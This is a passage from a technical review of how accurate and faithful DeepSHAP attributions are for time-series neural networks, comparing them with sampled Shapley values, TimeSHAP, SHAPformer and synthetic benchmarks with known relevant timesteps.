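| SGD | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

The limit on the difference had been set at 0.05, and at least eight of the ten highest-ranked days had to stay the same. All three networks passed, with all ten days unchanged. If each profile sums to 1, a difference of 0.034 means that 1.7 percent of the total moved between days.

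Doubling the number of coalitions changed every profile more than a new random draw did. If sampling noise were the only cause, doubling should usually have changed the profiles less, because the larger sample is less noisy. One possible explanation is that noise does not cancel in absolute values, so days with no effect still get some credit, which shrinks as the sample grows. Both changes are small, which shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are accurate. Cortesi and colleagues also do not claim a unique explanation when the past days are correlated.

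### Turning the check off

Setting `check_additivity=False` suppresses SHAP's additivity error but doesn't change the attributions. In a GitHub issue, a developer whose package uses SHAP suspected a bug in SHAP and turned the check off in the package's tests "for now", warning that the values might then be inaccurate. While the check is off, those tests can't detect new additivity errors, whatever their cause.

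SHAP's contributors check these sums to find errors. In a GitHub discussion of failing DeepExplainer tests, one contributor says careful testing is critical because DeepExplainer has to handle a wide range of models.

Turning the check off is reasonable if the user has measured the gap separately and found only rounding error. Otherwise, it's better to add the missing rule, rewrite the operation in supported steps, or use another estimator, as Cortesi and colleagues did. A plot of attributions looks the same whether the check passed or never ran, so readers need to know the size of the gap.

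### What a correct sum leaves open

Exact Shapley values always add up, so if the gap δ is larger than rounding error, the attributions are not exact. The errors of the individual timesteps sum to δ, so with T timesteps, at least one attribution must be wrong by |δ|/T or more. For example, if the gap is 0.48 over 48 hourly timesteps, at least one hour's attribution is off by 0.01 or more.

There is no corresponding maximum when the gap is zero, because errors of opposite sign can cancel, as they did in the minimum network.

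The same can happen with the repair in the DNA demonstration. Rescale, applied element by element, gives the right sum for almost any operation, even if each output depends on all the inputs, as it does here because of the softmax. Suppose a similar operation multiplies two values by their softmax weights and adds the products. If the values change from (0, 2) to (3, 3), the result rises from 1.76 to 3.

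| Method | First value | Second value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule used in the repair | 1.50 | −0.26 | 1.24 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The rule gives the second value the wrong sign, but the gap is still zero. BPNet's custom step can make the error much smaller by centring its values first, so the corrected DNA attributions may well be good, although checking their sum can't confirm this.

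Attributions that fail the check can divide the credit better than attributions that pass. In the LSTM example with ten forget gates, the attributions from ordinary gradients added up to far more than the correct total but gave every gate the same credit. Scaled down to the correct total, they give 0.064 to the starting memory and 0.028 to each gate, close to the exact values of 0.071 and 0.028. The product rule passes the check but skews the credit toward the last gates.

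Scaling doesn't always correct the attributions, however. In a PyTorch forum thread, *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, a user whose attributions didn't add up to the model's output noted that they could be rescaled to match it. Any set of numbers with a nonzero sum can be rescaled this way. In the attention head, scaling the ordinary gradients to the correct total of 5.5 would still assign the score 0.94 instead of 0.5, and it would remove the gap that revealed the problem.

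## Comparing DeepSHAP with direct estimates of Shapley values

DeepSHAP's attributions can add up to the correct total and still be wrong for individual timesteps. To check them, a user needs to compare them with Shapley values for the same prediction, estimated by running the model on mixtures of real and baseline inputs. These estimates use only the model's outputs, so missing or faulty layer rules can't affect them. Computing them is slow, but the user only has to do it for a sample of sequences.

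### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. It draws a random order of the inputs, starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. Each input's average change over many orders approaches its exact Shapley value. One order of n inputs takes n + 1 model runs, and the changes within it sum to the total change in output.

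Sampling more orders lets the comparison detect smaller errors. In the earlier example of ReLU(2a + b − 1), reading a adds 1 or 2 to the output, depending on the order, and Rescale's attribution differs from the average of 1.5 by 0.17. The standard deviation over orders is 0.5, so the standard error is 0.16 with ten random orders, about as large as Rescale's error, and 0.05 with 100. On average, the squared difference between DeepSHAP and a sampled reference is DeepSHAP's squared error plus the squared standard error of the reference, so too few samples make DeepSHAP look less accurate than it is.

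Running each order in reverse as well reduces the noise. For two readings, the estimate is then always 1.5, and the method is exact for any model whose inputs interact only in pairs.

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on random subsets S of the inputs and fits v(S) by a constant plus one coefficient for each input present, with the weights

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

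With ten inputs, KernelSHAP's regression gives a subset containing one input 70 times the weight of a subset containing five. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are the exact Shapley values, however nonlinear the model is. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit has to match the model on both. KernelSHAP's attributions therefore sum to the difference between the model's outputs on those two sets, even when the attributions are noisy. Some versions also penalize large coefficients, which reduces the noise but adds bias, so a reference calculation should leave the penalty out.

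Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models, whose exact Shapley values they could compute. With 10 and 79 features, KernelSHAP converged fastest when it paired each subset with its complement. With 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better. Adding 100 unused features to the smallest dataset slowed convergence, but least for these adaptive methods. A long sequence with many irrelevant timesteps probably resembles that case.

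*Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single KernelSHAP run does not show the variance of its estimates. The user should therefore repeat the run with new random subsets.

### Enumerating segments

Grouping timesteps into segments can remove the sampling noise. Ten segments have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so 1,024 masked inputs per baseline give exact Shapley values for the segments. With 100 baselines, that takes 102,400 model runs.

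Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of dividing a series into segments and spread each segment's score evenly over its timesteps. To compare these scores with DeepSHAP's, it is better to add up DeepSHAP's attributions within each segment, because spreading the scores would make any real variation within a segment look like an error.

Grouping can also hide errors. For the network that detects whether three readings are all 1, DeepSHAP gave the readings 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 1/3 each. If the first two readings form one segment and the third another, enumeration gives each segment 0.5. DeepSHAP's attributions also sum to 0.5 in each segment, so the comparison shows no error. Grouping can also make the two methods disagree even when DeepSHAP's attribution for every cell is exact, as in the earlier product of three cells.

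To test the timestep attributions, a user should therefore sample Shapley values for the cells and sum them over the same rows as DeepSHAP's values. Enumerating segments instead tests whether DeepSHAP's sums can be used in place of segment scores.

### Making the two sides comparable

*QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a fast method for a class of models built from products, benchmarks every method on the same value function, fitted model and inputs, so any differences come from the estimators. A similar comparison for DeepSHAP requires that DeepSHAP and the direct estimates use the same output, background set and grouping.

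Even a small mismatch in setup between the two methods can look like an estimation error. If DeepSHAP explains log-odds and KernelSHAP explains a probability, their attributions have different totals. If one method uses all the baselines and the other uses cluster centres to save time, they estimate different quantities.

It helps to report several measures of disagreement. *QuadraSHAP* uses the largest absolute difference for any input, which reveals a single badly wrong timestep that an average over hundreds of timesteps would hide. Rank correlation shows whether DeepSHAP ranks the timesteps correctly, even if the sizes of their attributions are wrong.

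### How large the error is in trained networks

Chen and colleagues classify DeepSHAP as biased, but that doesn't say how large its errors are in practice.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, measured the errors of several fast methods on three trained networks, using a baseline of zeros throughout. With a single baseline, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT with Rescale, so they ran only DeepLIFT.

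| Task | Network | Inputs | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | Fully connected | 18 | Exact, from 262,144 subsets |
| Patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers and one dense layer | 200 | Sampling until convergence |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 784 | Sampling until convergence |

They also introduced their own method, DASP, which estimates how much each input adds to the output on average for each possible number of other inputs present. It treats the sum arriving at each hidden unit as a normally distributed random variable, passes the mean and variance through the layers, and compares the average outputs with and without the input, so it doesn't need to run the network on individual subsets. DASP has its own bias because it assumes that the inputs to each hidden layer are independent.

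On all three tasks, DASP came closer to the reference than Rescale, RevealCancel or integrated gradients, in both root mean squared error and rank correlation. On the DNA task, the best backward-pass method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues recommended. Ancona and colleagues call the backward-pass methods "fast but coarse" approximations. They plot the errors without stating them in the text, so their results rank the methods but do not give a typical error that a user could expect elsewhere.

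KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling on the digits. Ancona and colleagues suspect that its linear fit is the cause, but that fit gives exact Shapley values for any model once it covers every subset of the inputs. It seems more likely that KernelSHAP had too few samples to estimate 784 coefficients well.

These results predate current transformers, and none of the three networks has recurrent or attention layers. The DNA network is the closest to a sequence model, but it averages over all positions before its dense layer, so it has no long chain of steps like the one that pushed credit toward recent timesteps in the LSTM example. The test also used a single baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the error remains after averaging over a background set.

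More recent work offers better reference values, at least for small models. *Verified SHAP* calculates upper and lower bounds that are guaranteed to contain a neural network's exact Shapley values, so a DeepSHAP attribution outside those bounds would be wrong. On three tabular datasets, neither KernelSHAP nor a newer estimator matched the accuracy of *Verified SHAP* within the available memory. However, the networks in these tests were not sequence models. Cortesi and colleagues studied sequence models, but their attributions don't show how far DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP differ on the same network.

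### TimeSHAP and methods that score windows

Several estimators reduce computation by exploiting the structure of a sequence. TimeSHAP, the KernelSHAP variant for recurrent networks by Bento and colleagues, scores events, features and cells, where a cell is one feature at one event. It scores an event by replacing all its features together, and a feature by replacing it throughout the sequence. Cell scores need further grouping because there are so many cells.

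TimeSHAP first prunes the old history:

1. Split the sequence into an older part and a newer part, starting with only the latest event in the newer part.
2. Compute the exact Shapley values of the two parts, which takes four subsets.
3. If the older part's value is larger than a chosen tolerance, move the split one event further back and repeat.
4. Otherwise, treat the whole older part as a single player.

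This worked well for the bank-fraud model, where recent events dominated. The variation in the last column is the standard deviation over ten runs divided by the mean attribution.

| Tolerance | Median number of players | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10% | 1.71 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Even with a tolerance of 0.025, the attributions varied about as much as their average size. Events with attributions near zero inflate this ratio of variation to average size, but it still suggests that TimeSHAP is a poor reference for DeepSHAP unless the pruned sequence is short enough to enumerate. Pruning can also hide important events. If one old event adds 0.2 to the score and another subtracts 0.2, the older part of the sequence has a value near zero and TimeSHAP merges them.

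TimeSHAP individually scores only the cells where an important event meets an important feature, and groups the rest. In Bento and colleagues' example of 60 events and 10 features, two events and three features matter after pruning, which leaves six separate cells. The remaining cells of those events and features form five groups, the pruned history forms another, and all other cells form the last. That makes 13 players instead of 600. In one real sequence with more than 2,000 cells, the amount of the latest transaction contributed 0.21 to a fraud score of 0.57. However, TimeSHAP can miss a cell if other cells cancel its effect in both its event score and its feature score.

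WindowSHAP treats each window of consecutive timesteps as one player. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses long windows for unimportant stretches and short ones around important events. For a model that predicts whether a country will default on its debt, this could separate a year of gradual decline from a shock in the last week.

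Grouping readings saves more time when it is done before estimating Shapley values than after. In a test with 44 industrial sensors and actuators, *ShaTS* first grouped all the readings from each device, so it computed 44 values whatever the length of the window, and its running time stayed nearly constant. Computing a value for every reading and adding them up afterwards soon took longer than the one-second limit for real-time use as the window grew.

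### Models that learn to explain themselves

Another approach does most of the computation during training. In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) present ShapTST, a transformer with a second output that estimates Shapley values alongside the prediction. During training, they mask random timesteps, features and cells with zeros. The second output learns attributions whose sum over the unmasked inputs matches the change in the prediction. This is similar to running KernelSHAP's regression once for the whole dataset.

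Cheng and colleagues found that ShapTST was 3.5 to 4.7 times faster than TimeSHAP on four datasets. ShapTST's faithfulness score was 0.688 against TimeSHAP's 0.650 on a dataset of human activities, and the two were within 0.01 on the other three. These scores don't measure how close either method is to exact Shapley values. Additivity isn't evidence that ShapTST is close to them either, because its last step enforces additivity by spreading any gap evenly over all the cells.

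SHAPformer, the model by Hertel and colleagues that can drop inputs, computes its explanations from every subset of 13 or 14 feature groups. It forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the previous week. Each past day's load is one group, and each other feature, such as temperature, is its own group. SHAPformer removes a group by setting the attention weights for that group to zero. During training, each group has a 50 percent chance of being masked, so the model learns to forecast with groups missing.

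Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with an ordinary transformer explained by permutation sampling, using ten orders and their reverses:

| Method | Synthetic data | Real load data |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling of individual inputs | 1,124 s | 484 s |
| Permutation sampling of groups | 7.8 s | 3.5 s |
| SHAPformer, all subsets of groups | 21.9 s | 0.6 s |

SHAPformer was about 50 times faster than ordinary permutation sampling on the synthetic data and 800 times faster on the real data. Much of the gain comes from grouping, which alone made permutation sampling about 140 times faster. On the synthetic data, grouped permutation sampling was faster than SHAPformer, but it estimated the values from only a few orders. SHAPformer's forecast errors were about 1 percent higher than the ordinary transformer's, and it took about 12 times as long to train.

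SHAPformer's values are exact only for its own way of removing inputs. It learns to make the best forecast from whatever inputs are present, so its values are closer to conditional Shapley values than to the marginal ones that DeepSHAP estimates. If DeepSHAP is applied to an ordinary transformer, the two methods also explain different networks. A disagreement between them would therefore not show that either is wrong.

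The same problem affects SHAPformer's synthetic test. Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 two-week series by combining a daily load curve with weekend, holiday and seasonal effects, a slowly changing multiplier and random noise. They added two features that had no effect. They computed reference Shapley values for the generating rule itself, redrawing the absent inputs 1,000 times and excluding impossible combinations.

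SHAPformer's average feature importances were close to the reference, except that it underestimated the small effect of the month. Permutation sampling on the ordinary transformer differed considerably from the reference for the past load, the hour and the day of the week, though it correctly gave the two useless features almost no importance. But permutation sampling filled in absent inputs independently, while the reference preserved the dependencies between them, so their results would differ even if the transformer had learned the rule perfectly and the sampling had no error. The test shows that SHAPformer recovers most of the generating rule, but Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that a correct explanation of a model that learned something else could differ from the reference.

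### What each method costs

DeepSHAP needs "a single backward pass per reference", as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) puts it, in addition to the forward runs. For the hospital example with 48 hours, 10 features and 100 baselines, the amounts of work for one output are very different:

| Method | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 100 combined forward and backward passes |
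| All subsets of 10 segments | 102,400 model runs |
| KernelSHAP with 2,048 subsets | 204,800 model runs |
| Ten orders of the 480 cells and their reverses | About 960,000 model runs |

Even if a combined pass takes as long as four ordinary runs, DeepSHAP is about 250 times faster than enumerating all coalitions of the ten segments. With ten coalition sizes and one baseline of zeros, DASP would need 4,800 evaluations, each taking about twice as long as an ordinary run.

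DeepSHAP loses some of its advantage when a model has many outputs, because each output needs its own backward pass. Explaining all 168 hours of a weekly load forecast against 100 baselines takes 16,800 backward passes. Methods that mask inputs get all 168 forecasts from the same runs of the model. SHAPformer, which needs no baselines, covers every subset of its 13 groups in 8,192 runs.

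## Tests in which the relevant timesteps are known

An attribution that matches the Shapley values perfectly may still not reflect what the network uses. To test this directly, researchers need a problem in which they already know which timesteps matter, and they can build one in two ways.

Researchers can generate sequences whose labels depend on chosen timesteps, train a network on them, and score the attributions against those timesteps. The score depends on both the attribution method and what the network learned, which may differ from the intended rule. Researchers can instead build the rule into the network by setting its weights by hand or compiling a program into them, so that they know what the network computes for any input.

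### When the network learns a different rule

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trained network can easily depart from the planted rule. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one per class. Each image had a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge, and the shapes of both objects differed between the classes. The network classified both images correctly. Shown only the edge objects, it was still right every time, but with only the central objects it was right half the time, no better than guessing.

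A benchmark that counted both objects as relevant would penalize a faithful attribution for this network, as in the earlier example of readings 5 and 95.

These tests can also make a method look better than it is. If the planted signal is a sudden spike, a method that ignores the network and reports only the size of each reading will rank the spike near the top. DeepSHAP multiplies the difference between each reading and its baseline by that reading's multiplier, so it gets some of this advantage whatever the network does.

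### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by skipping the training. Their main network decides which of four colours covers the most pixels in an image. It starts from a detector for a single whole number N, made of ReLU units:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

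The first function is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for the rest, so the second is 1 only at N. A colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a colour detector adds up three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. It responds only if all three numbers match. Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

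Because the network only counts, all pixels of a colour matter equally. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, a pixel of another colour lowers it, and a background pixel has no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the correct answers for the three kinds of pixel at 1, −1 and 0.

They also added channels that respond to any colour other than the four and the background, and fed these into the counting layers with random weights. An unfamiliar colour therefore disturbs the output, as unfamiliar inputs can disturb a trained network. Zhang and colleagues used this effect to show that tests that insert or delete pixels can rank attribution methods badly.

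To score a method, they first scale its attributions so that the largest positive one is 1 and the largest negative one is −1. With a for the scaled attributions and g for the correct answers,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a method fails if its F1 is below 0.5. A single failure shows that the method isn't faithful for every network of this type, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is.

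DeepSHAP passed Zhang and colleagues' test when they ignored the signs of its attributions. It failed when they compared only the positive attributions with the pixels that raise the probability, and when they compared only the negative attributions with the pixels that lower it. DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues saw similar mixtures of signs when they applied it to VGG16, a trained image classifier, although the correct attributions for that model are unknown.

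For comparison, suppose an image has two pixels of the winning colour and four of other colours, and a method gives all six attributions of size 1 with random signs. If exactly half of each group come out positive, F1 is 1 when signs are ignored. Three pixels have positive attributions but only one of them should, so for positive attributions precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. For negative attributions, F1 is 0.57. DeepSHAP failed even on the negative attributions, the easier half of the test, but its signs weren't necessarily worse than random, because attributions of uneven size also lower recall.

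### Are the layer rules to blame?

The baseline, rather than the layer rules, may have caused some of the sign errors. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSHAP an all-black baseline, but the images' true background was a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20). Black is one of the unfamiliar colours that activate the extra channels. Integrated gradients failed the unsigned test with the black baseline but passed it with the true background. They do not report testing DeepSHAP with the true background.

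With the true background as the baseline, all pixels of one colour are interchangeable, so their exact Shapley values are equal. Any mixture of signs within a colour would then be an error in DeepSHAP. With a black baseline, replacing a black pixel with a coloured one also turns off the extra channels at that position. Those channels have random weights, so even the exact Shapley values could differ between pixels of the same colour.

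Zhang and colleagues also computed attributions for the probability after the softmax, which Shrikumar and colleagues advise against. So the poor result could be due to the baseline, the choice of output, the layer rules, or a combination of these.

DeepSHAP did much better in a second environment, where black really was the background. A 17-layer network with 675,033 parameters counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder after division by 30. For 100 white pixels the output is 10, so by symmetry each white pixel has an exact Shapley value of 0.1. DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and LRP all reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image. However, this test didn't measure whether the attributions had the right sign, so it couldn't have revealed the earlier problem.

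Even exact Shapley values would fail this test on some images. An image with 90 white pixels has a remainder of 0, the same as a black image, so the attributions must sum to zero. By symmetry they are all zero, although removing any one white pixel would change the output to 29.

AttributionLab's tasks all use images, and its networks have only convolutional and fully connected layers. If the sign problem also occurred in sequence models, it would affect signed row sums most, because cells with wrong signs could cancel an hour's real effect. The hour would still be identifiable from sums of absolute values.

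### Boxes hidden in noise

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created the founding benchmark for sequences. They filled tables of 50 timesteps and 50 features with noise and chose some cells to be informative, adding 1 to those cells in the positive class and subtracting 1 in the negative class. In the Middle Box datasets the informative cells form a fixed block in the centre, and in Moving Box the block's position varies. Other datasets have a few informative timesteps, a few informative features, or classes that differ in the signal's position rather than its value. Ten such designs and seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets. They also used images of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time.

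The models tested were LSTMs, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which apply convolutions along the time axis. Results were reported only for models with more than 95 percent accuracy, but a model could reach that accuracy while ignoring almost the entire informative block. In the standard version of Middle Box, more than 35 percent of the 2,500 cells, or over 875, are informative. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with variance 1, a model that averages k informative cells and checks the sign is right with probability Φ(√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy would be 95.8 percent with three cells and 99.9 percent with ten.

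Ismail and colleagues recognize that a model might not need every informative cell. They rank the cells by attribution and mask the top ones that together hold a given share of the total attribution, from 0 to 100 percent. They replace the masked cells with fresh noise from the original distribution, so that the model doesn't see unfamiliar values, and use the drop in accuracy to judge whether those cells mattered. They still compute precision and recall against the whole planted block.

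Both measures weight cells by their attributions. Suppose four cells have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the first and third are informative. Masking the top two gives a precision of 4/(4 + 3) = 0.57 and a recall of 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. This version of recall doesn't measure how many informative cells a method finds. A method that attributed everything to one informative cell and nothing to the other 874 would have a recall of 1. This is fairer when a model takes shortcuts, but high recall is no evidence that an explanation is complete.

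### How DeepSHAP scored

Ismail and colleagues report DeepSHAP's scores for the temporal convolutional network. The scores are areas under the precision and recall curves as more cells are masked, and higher is better.

| Method | Middle Box, precision | Middle Box, recall | Moving Box, precision | Moving Box, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
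| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with temporal saliency rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

DeepSHAP had the highest precision of the three methods without rescaling, but its scores look weak compared with chance. If more than 35 percent of the cells are informative, a random ranking has a precision above 0.35 at every level of masking. The area under the random ranking's precision curve is about the same as its precision if the curve covers the whole range of masking, and smaller if it omits part of the range. DeepSHAP's 0.344 on Middle Box is therefore close to chance or modestly better, and its 0.288 on Moving Box leaves even less margin over chance.

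Ismail and colleagues found that no attribution method was clearly the best across all the datasets. The choice of network made more difference than the choice of method. For LSTMs, masking the top-ranked input cells generally reduced accuracy about as much as masking random ones.

The results for recurrent networks and transformers may reflect the software more than DeepSHAP itself. Ismail and colleagues used Captum, which does not fully support recurrent and attention layers and probably supported them less in 2020.

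When Ismail and colleagues scored timesteps and features separately in their benchmark, the methods were better at finding informative timesteps than informative features. They tended to highlight nearly every feature in an informative timestep, whatever its value. This problem matters less to someone who needs to know which hour set off an alarm than to someone who needs to know which vital sign did.

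The cause seems to be partly how networks read the table. An ordinary convolutional network that treated the table as an image gave clearer maps than the temporal one, which combines all the features of a timestep. The temporal network's maps also improved when it received each digit as a single series of 784 values. Ismail and colleagues conclude that attributions fail when the input has both a time and a feature dimension, but they do not give a mathematical reason.

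### Rescaling the scores by timestep

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, uses the better timestep scores to improve the cell scores. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attributions for the original sequence.
2. Set all the features at one timestep to zero, compute the attributions again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole table. This is the timestep's score. Repeat for every timestep.
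3. In each timestep whose score exceeds a threshold, mask the features one at a time and score each in the same way.
4. Multiply each feature's score by its timestep's score.

Ismail and colleagues describe step 3 as masking a feature at that timestep, and the algorithm in the conference supplement does this. The formula in another version of the paper seems to mask the feature over the whole sequence, so anyone using the method should check which version the code follows.

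Rescaling clearly improved the maps for most methods, including DeepSHAP, but not for SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between baseline and input. The published scores include rescaling only with plain gradients, so how much it would raise DeepSHAP's precision is unknown.

Rescaling also favours the kind of pattern in the benchmark. In a linear model with a baseline of zeros, masking a cell changes only that cell's attribution. Suppose two cells each contribute 1, but the first is in a timestep whose contributions add up to 10 in absolute value, and the second is the only contributor in its timestep. After rescaling, the first scores 10 and the second scores 1. This helps when the informative cells share timesteps, as they do in a block. In a hospital record, it would make a decisive reading rank lower if that reading were the only contributor in its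 timestep. The rescaled scores also have no sign and don't add up to the prediction.

It also takes a lot of computation. With 50 timesteps and 50 features, it needs 50 + 250 = 300 sets of attributions even if it rescores the features in only a tenth of the timesteps. For DeepSHAP with 100 baselines, that is 30,000 passes. A version that scores each timestep and each feature once needs 100 sets.

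A published review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, agreed that results on such synthetic data might not carry over to real data, but saw some value in the benchmark as a "unit test". That description seems fair. If a method can't find a large block in plain noise, something is wrong, but the benchmark can't always show whether the method or the network is at fault.

### Spikes and hidden states

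Later benchmarks used much smaller signals. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (2023), Leung, Rooke and colleagues trained a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on three tasks. In the first, three series contain random spikes, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in series one and stays at 1. In the second, the label changes two timesteps after that spike. In the third, the data come from a system that switches between hidden states. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

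| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.021 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| Dynamask, which learns a mask over the cells | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT, the paper's own method | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

The text lists DeepSHAP among the methods compared, but the tables report Gradient SHAP instead. These benchmarks therefore include no DeepSHAP score, and DeepLIFT is the closest substitute. Leung and colleagues also used Captum, so if their GRU was PyTorch's built-in version, the DeepLIFT row mostly measures ordinary gradients multiplied by the distance from the baseline.

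DeepLIFT's high scores on the spike tasks are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a spike is far from any ordinary baseline and stands out regardless of what the network does. On the hidden-state task, DeepLIFT's score was less than a tenth of the best score.

A model could also take a shortcut on the spike tasks. Only the first spike in series one counts as a correct attribution, and Leung and colleagues note that the gradient-based methods also highlight later spikes. But any spike in that series proves that the label is already 1, so a GRU that gradually forgets the first spike could well rely on a more recent one. The later highlights would then be faithful to the model.

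How the score is computed also matters. Many of Dynamask's scores are tied, and its result on the hidden-state task falls from 0.278 to 0.038 with a different method of calculating the area.

### DNA motifs

Planted DNA patterns, or motifs, are also data rules, but they give a network fewer shortcuts. For example, if the positive sequences are 200 random letters with AGATAAG inserted somewhere, the insertion adds about 1.5 to the expected count of As and Ts. That count varies by about 7 between random sequences, so a network can't learn much from composition. It also can't rely on a fragment such as GATA, which appears in roughly half of random 200-letter sequences, so it has to use most of the motif to be accurate.

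This makes the earlier DNA test by Shrikumar and colleagues more informative than its age and size suggest. Replacing Rescale on one layer restored the missing credit for TAL1 without changing the network, so what the network had learned can't have been the cause. The test used DeepLIFT, not DeepSHAP, but DeepSHAP's averaging over a background set would not have changed the Rescale rule.

Motif tests can still count faithful attributions as wrong if they treat every planted letter as equally relevant. A binding pattern often tolerates changes at some positions, and if the network has learned this, faithful attributions for the letters there should be small.

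### When no timestep decides the class

All these tests assume that the relevant information lies in a set of cells. *What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) examines classes that differ in a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. Brain recordings are a practical example. The earlier workshop paper *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* notes that clinicians commonly interpret them by frequency.

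Schröder and colleagues ran ten experiments on series built from sine waves. In four, the label depended on a short pattern at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, it depended on frequency, phase shift or amplitude. They tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. They didn't test DeepSHAP. The methods systematically failed to give relevant explanations when the class depended on a hidden property such as frequency instead of a particular stretch of time. Schröder and colleagues ran similar experiments on a real dataset for predicting machine failures.

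Some of the networks hadn't learned the rule. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the LSTM classified 97.5 percent of series correctly by frequency but only 51.6 percent by phase shift. No attribution could have revealed a phase rule that this LSTM didn't use. A temporal convolutional network reached 98.4 percent on the phase task, so its attributions provide a fairer test.

A small network shows why even a perfect calculation would disappoint here. Let the output be the strength of frequency k in a series of T timesteps:

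$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_t x_t \cos\tfrac{2\pi k t}{T}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin\tfrac{2\pi k t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If the series is a pure wave of that frequency and the baseline is zero, the exact Shapley value of timestep t is

$$\phi_t = \frac{T}{2}\,x_t^2$$

DeepSHAP's attributions are exact here, because the Rescale rule is exact for the square of a weighted sum. For a daily cycle with an amplitude of 1 over 48 hours, the output is 576. An hour at a peak or trough gets 24, and an hour where the wave crosses zero gets 0. If the whole wave moves by six hours, the output is still 576, but the hours that had 24 now get 0 and those that had 0 now get 24. The attributions are accurate and add up to the output, but a reader would probably conclude from them that the network responds to high and low readings at particular hours.

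The solution is to attribute the output to frequencies instead of timesteps. A user can place an inverse Fourier transform, which builds a series from its frequencies, in front of the network and treat the frequencies as the inputs. The transform is linear, so DeepSHAP needs no new rule for it, and in the example DeepSHAP attributes all 576 to the daily frequency. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) uses integrated gradients to attribute outputs to frequencies. Schröder and colleagues suggest extracting the suspected property before training, which also makes it an input that can receive an attribution. Both approaches require the user to guess what kind of property matters.

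### A rule set by hand in an attention head

Ismail, Leung, Schröder and their colleagues all trained their sequence models, which leaves some doubt about what the models learned. Zhang and colleagues leave transformers to later work. Testing DeepSHAP on a transformer with hand-set weights would remove that doubt, but deciding which attributions count as correct would still take some care.

Suppose an attention head outputs the value at whichever of two timesteps carries a marker. If both or neither are marked, it averages the two values. In the real sequence, timestep 1 has the marker and the values are 4 and 7, so the output is 4. In the baseline, timestep 2 has the marker and the values are 2 and 3, so the output is 3.

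| Timesteps taken from the real sequence | Markers | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Timestep 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Timestep 1 | Both | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Timestep 2 | Neither | 2, 7 | 4.5 |
| Both | Timestep 1 | 4, 7 | 4 |

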